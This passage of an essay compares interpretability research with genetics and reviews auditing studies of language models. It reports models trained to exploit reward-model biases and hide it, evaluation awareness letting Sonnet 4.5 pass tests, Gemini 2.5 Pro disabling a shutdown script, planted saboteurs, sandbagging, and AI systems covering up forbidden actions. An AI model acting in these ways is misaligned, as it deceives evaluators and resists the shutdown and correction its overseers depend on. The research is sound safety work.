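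"The Einstein feature" is therefore a poor contribution claim, because with a different dictionary the credit would go to several other features. A difference claim about a particular direction still holds under a different dictionary, just as it does when another training run fails to find that direction. But the choice of dictionary does matter to difference claims that require "all the other features" to be held constant. With the six-feature dictionary, one can change a square from blue to red and leave "square" alone, but with the nine-feature dictionary one has to lower "blue square" and raise "red square", and no single-feature change corresponds to a change of colour. The dictionary is thus part of the background, and researchers need to say which one they used.

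### When any algorithm fits

Evidence from causal abstraction also depends on how researchers choose to match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a flexible enough matching can fit any network to any algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, which treat each step of the algorithm as a direction or group of directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and the proof applies when researchers drop that restriction.

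The task with two pairs of shapes roughly illustrates why. It has 81 possible inputs, and a layer will usually be in a slightly different state for each one. A complicated enough map could work like a table that matches each of the 81 states with the algorithm's result for the first pair. To change that result, the map could substitute whichever state leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The tests would then succeed even if the network never compared the shapes, because the comparison would be built into the map.

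This is a serious problem for the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a contribution claim about how the network's parts produce the answer. It does not affect a difference claim that specifies the change directly in terms of activations. If copying certain activations from one run into another changes the output from "false" to "true", that is a fact however the activations are interpreted. But a claim such as "changing the network's belief about the first pair changes its answer" relies on the map, and it becomes less informative as the map becomes more complex.

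Allowing only linear maps may be reasonable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no large pretrained language model was known to use a non-linear representation for a variable with a causal role. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do use such representations, and neuroscientists who match brain activity to models disagree about whether linear maps are too strict or too lenient. The restriction is an empirical assumption about how networks store information, and a researcher who reports a successful match should state it.

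### Later layers that compensate

Language models can compensate for a missing part within a single run, much as the zebrafish without *egfl7* compensated for a missing gene. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another attention layer made up for part of the loss. The weights do not change during a run, so the later layers must already be able to compensate.

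In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the units that make up these layers, from several families of model running on ordinary text. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete. It varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the later layers overcorrected, so that removing a head had the opposite of the expected effect.

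They identified two mechanisms that offset some of the loss when a head is removed. First, the model rescales its activations according to their overall size before computing its final scores. Removing a head's output often reduces that size, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Second, a small number of later units normally cancel part of what the head wrote, and they cancel less when the head is gone.

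Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. If we remove the head and let the later layers respond, they might restore 1.2, so the score drops by only 0.8. The head makes a difference of 2.0 if the later layers stay fixed and 0.8 if they can respond, so neither number is its true contribution. Self-repair is therefore a strong objection to contribution claims. It counts against difference claims only when they omit the background or rest on an average that hides large variation between prompts.

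A model can also compensate during training. Nadaf tried to delete the persona subspace from the weights of a misaligned model, but adding the subspace back restored the behaviour at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97 per cent of it lay within the subspace that the edit was supposed to have removed. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a smaller model, in which subtracting a fixed amount of a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They think training counteracted the subtraction. When they instead removed the direction completely, as Nadaf had tried to do, misalignment fell in both of the models they tried. Two interventions that sound alike therefore had opposite effects, just as mutation and knockdown gave different results in the zebrafish. The subtraction result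 comes from a single training run, so it needs repeating.

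## Understanding a network and using its features as research tools

Self-repair makes it hard to say how a network produces its behaviour, but researchers can still learn something by steering with a feature they only partly understand. Waters distinguished explaining known phenomena from investigating unknown ones. Interpretability can likewise be judged by how much of a network's behaviour it explains or by what researchers discover by using it. Those discoveries may have little to do with the features themselves, just as the worm researchers used a gene to learn why axons break.

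Interpretability researchers already compare their field to biology. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath think that understanding AI models is more like natural science than engineering, because nobody deliberately programmed the models' mechanisms. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic and the team Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind both used to aim for full reverse engineering, a complete account of how a network's parts compute its outputs.

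### Tracing one answer through a model

The best-known attempt to explain a commercial model in this way is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the layers that process each token separately. Keep the attention layers as they are in the original.
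2. For one prompt, add error terms to make up the difference between the imitation and the original.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the scores of possible next tokens. This gives a network of connections called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
5. Change those features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

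For example, Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports a difference claim that the graph predicted, so it is good evidence for the intermediate step. But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

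Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error terms. Because the method takes the attention layers' behaviour as given, it also doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. Each graph covers a single prompt. The researchers call their findings "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in some contexts but may not in others.

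### The case for full understanding

Success on a quarter of prompts is poor if the aim is to explain the whole network, but it may be a reasonable start. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model from outside to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment rules out little, and the programmer may miss a wrong assumption, whereas someone who can inspect the whole program as it runs notices many at once. Gao thinks this matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

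He also argues that future systems will probably look very different from present ones. People who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, whereas a fix found by trial and error may fail without warning.

Gao also points to progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models with few connections, so the result does not show that anyone could simplify an existing model as much.

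One reader replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can take in. To be certain of any answer about the model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for all of it. Geneticists were in a similar position, since the difference principle holds only within a given population and background. If networks are similar, even a complete explanation would be a large collection of local ones.

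### The pragmatic programme

Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues gave up on complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that they spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. They learned much more from trying them on practical tasks, where the results were often disappointing. They now recommend choosing a task that bears on a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first.

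Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at detecting that it was being tested, and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team made a steering direction for this "evaluation awareness" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Autoencoder features worked no better, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

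This is a striking investigative success, but it depends on what the direction contains. Nanda and colleagues say in a footnote that the direction might include something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubt this happened. The difference claim holds either way, but it supports a conclusion about how the model behaves outside tests only if they are right.

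Another of their examples did not involve features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two instructions conflicted. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. So the pragmatic programme defends useful research by people who know how to study models, and features are just one of the tools they might use.

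Some critics think the programme will crowd out discovery. One commenter argued that important scientific advances usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should follow curiosity, but they think too much of it already does. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding.

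The history of genetics partly supports the critics. Muller could use crosses to count lethal mutations because Morgan's group had already explained how genes pass from parent to offspring. There are similar cases in AI. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another kind of language model. But Muller needed only an explanation of inheritance, not an account of how flies develop. The history supports explaining some things well before using them as tools, which requires much less than full reverse engineering.

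Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why. The team still does basic research, though it now also studies models at less detailed levels.

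### A game of finding the hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a problem they had not been told about. They trained a model on invented documents describing about 50 biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

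Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. They could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools, and all but one could also search the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective, but that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and the team without access to it failed. Nanda and colleagues add that a small part of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An investigator of a real model might have no such documents to find.

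Lindsey and colleagues also studied this model, but they already knew its objective and wanted to explain how it worked. One feature, which responded to the invented study of reward models, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of a verse about the poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model's habit of recommending chocolate depended mostly on other pathways, so these features did not account for all the behaviour the training had produced.

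Finding an objective is harder than explaining one that is already known. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built an open copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and found an autoencoder feature that was active where the copy exploited a bias. In the original model, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped anyone who did not already know the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested ways of catching models that deliberately underperform, argues more generally that success after the answer is known is not strong evidence that a method would have worked in a blind test.

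Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a method from the skill of the people using it. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game repeatedly. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to finding it.

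*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of interpretability. The benchmark's 56 models cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and most of the models rarely admit to theirs. An agent investigates each model, then makes ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it named the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful addition, a helper model that wrote many text fragments for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Autoencoder features helped little, and steering the target towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent.

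The results depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. In one group of models that had learned it from documents, tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The tools made almost no difference when the models had learned from examples of the behaviour. The model in the 2025 game had also learned from documents, so it may have been unusually easy to investigate with interpretability tools. But some of the tools gave useful evidence that the agent failed to use, so the scores partly reflect how well the agent used the evidence.

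A newer tool has done better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the alternatives on an auditing benchmark and could succeed without access to the training data, which removes the main doubt about the 2025 game. The tool also revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had detected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the descriptions may be false and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

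### Differences nobody has sampled

Genetics may still be a poor model for interpretability when it comes to judging whether an AI system is safe. Bridges could explain his flies without knowing what the purple mutation would do in a stock he had never bred. A company releasing a model needs some assurance about conditions nobody has tested, but a difference claim covers only the inputs and background it names.

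Testing more does not easily solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each request, independently, and $n$ tests find nothing. The largest $p$ that this result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate $p$ could still be 0.0003, which would mean 300 failures a day for a model that receives a million requests. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests because it could distinguish them from real use.

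*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones, using only the models' behaviour. The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its overall reports and averages hid the evidence in individual conversations. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they warn that a model able to recognise an audit might behave well until after its release.

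Defenders of partial knowledge reply that it can tell investigators what to test. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda argued that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still help if researchers combined it with other methods. The benefit could be large. Suppose a model fails to detect one test in 10,000, and misbehaves only in those tests, 8 per cent of the time. Investigators would need about 375,000 ordinary tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any misbehaviour, but only 36 if they could switch off the model's ability to detect tests.

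Biologists use partial knowledge in the same way. Once they knew that zebrafish without *egfl7* increase their production of emilins, they had a good reason to study what happens when both are missing. But that knowledge would not lead them to a substitute gene whose activity never changes. Similarly, switching off evaluation awareness would not reveal a model that misbehaves only after some unknown trigger. Partial knowledge makes problems easier to find, but it doesn't show that none remain. Nanda accepts this limit in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where he predicts, without much confidence, that interpretability will never be truly reliable and treats it as one reasonable method among several.

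To make their case, defenders of the pragmatic approach would need to show in blind tests that knowledge of a model's internals uncovers concealed problems that behavioural tests using the same resources miss. *AuditBench* is mostly evidence against them so far, though the newer work with verbal descriptions supports them. They would also need results for problems that arose in ordinary training, since researchers planted the problems in these games.

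Advocates of full understanding would need to explain a widely used model well enough to predict its behaviour correctly on inputs chosen by someone else, including rare ones. They would also need to show that whatever the explanation leaves out, such as the error terms in an attribution graph, cannot produce serious misbehaviour. Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards such explanations, for example by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still works. But when he wrote in December 2025, every existing method scored zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues could devise.
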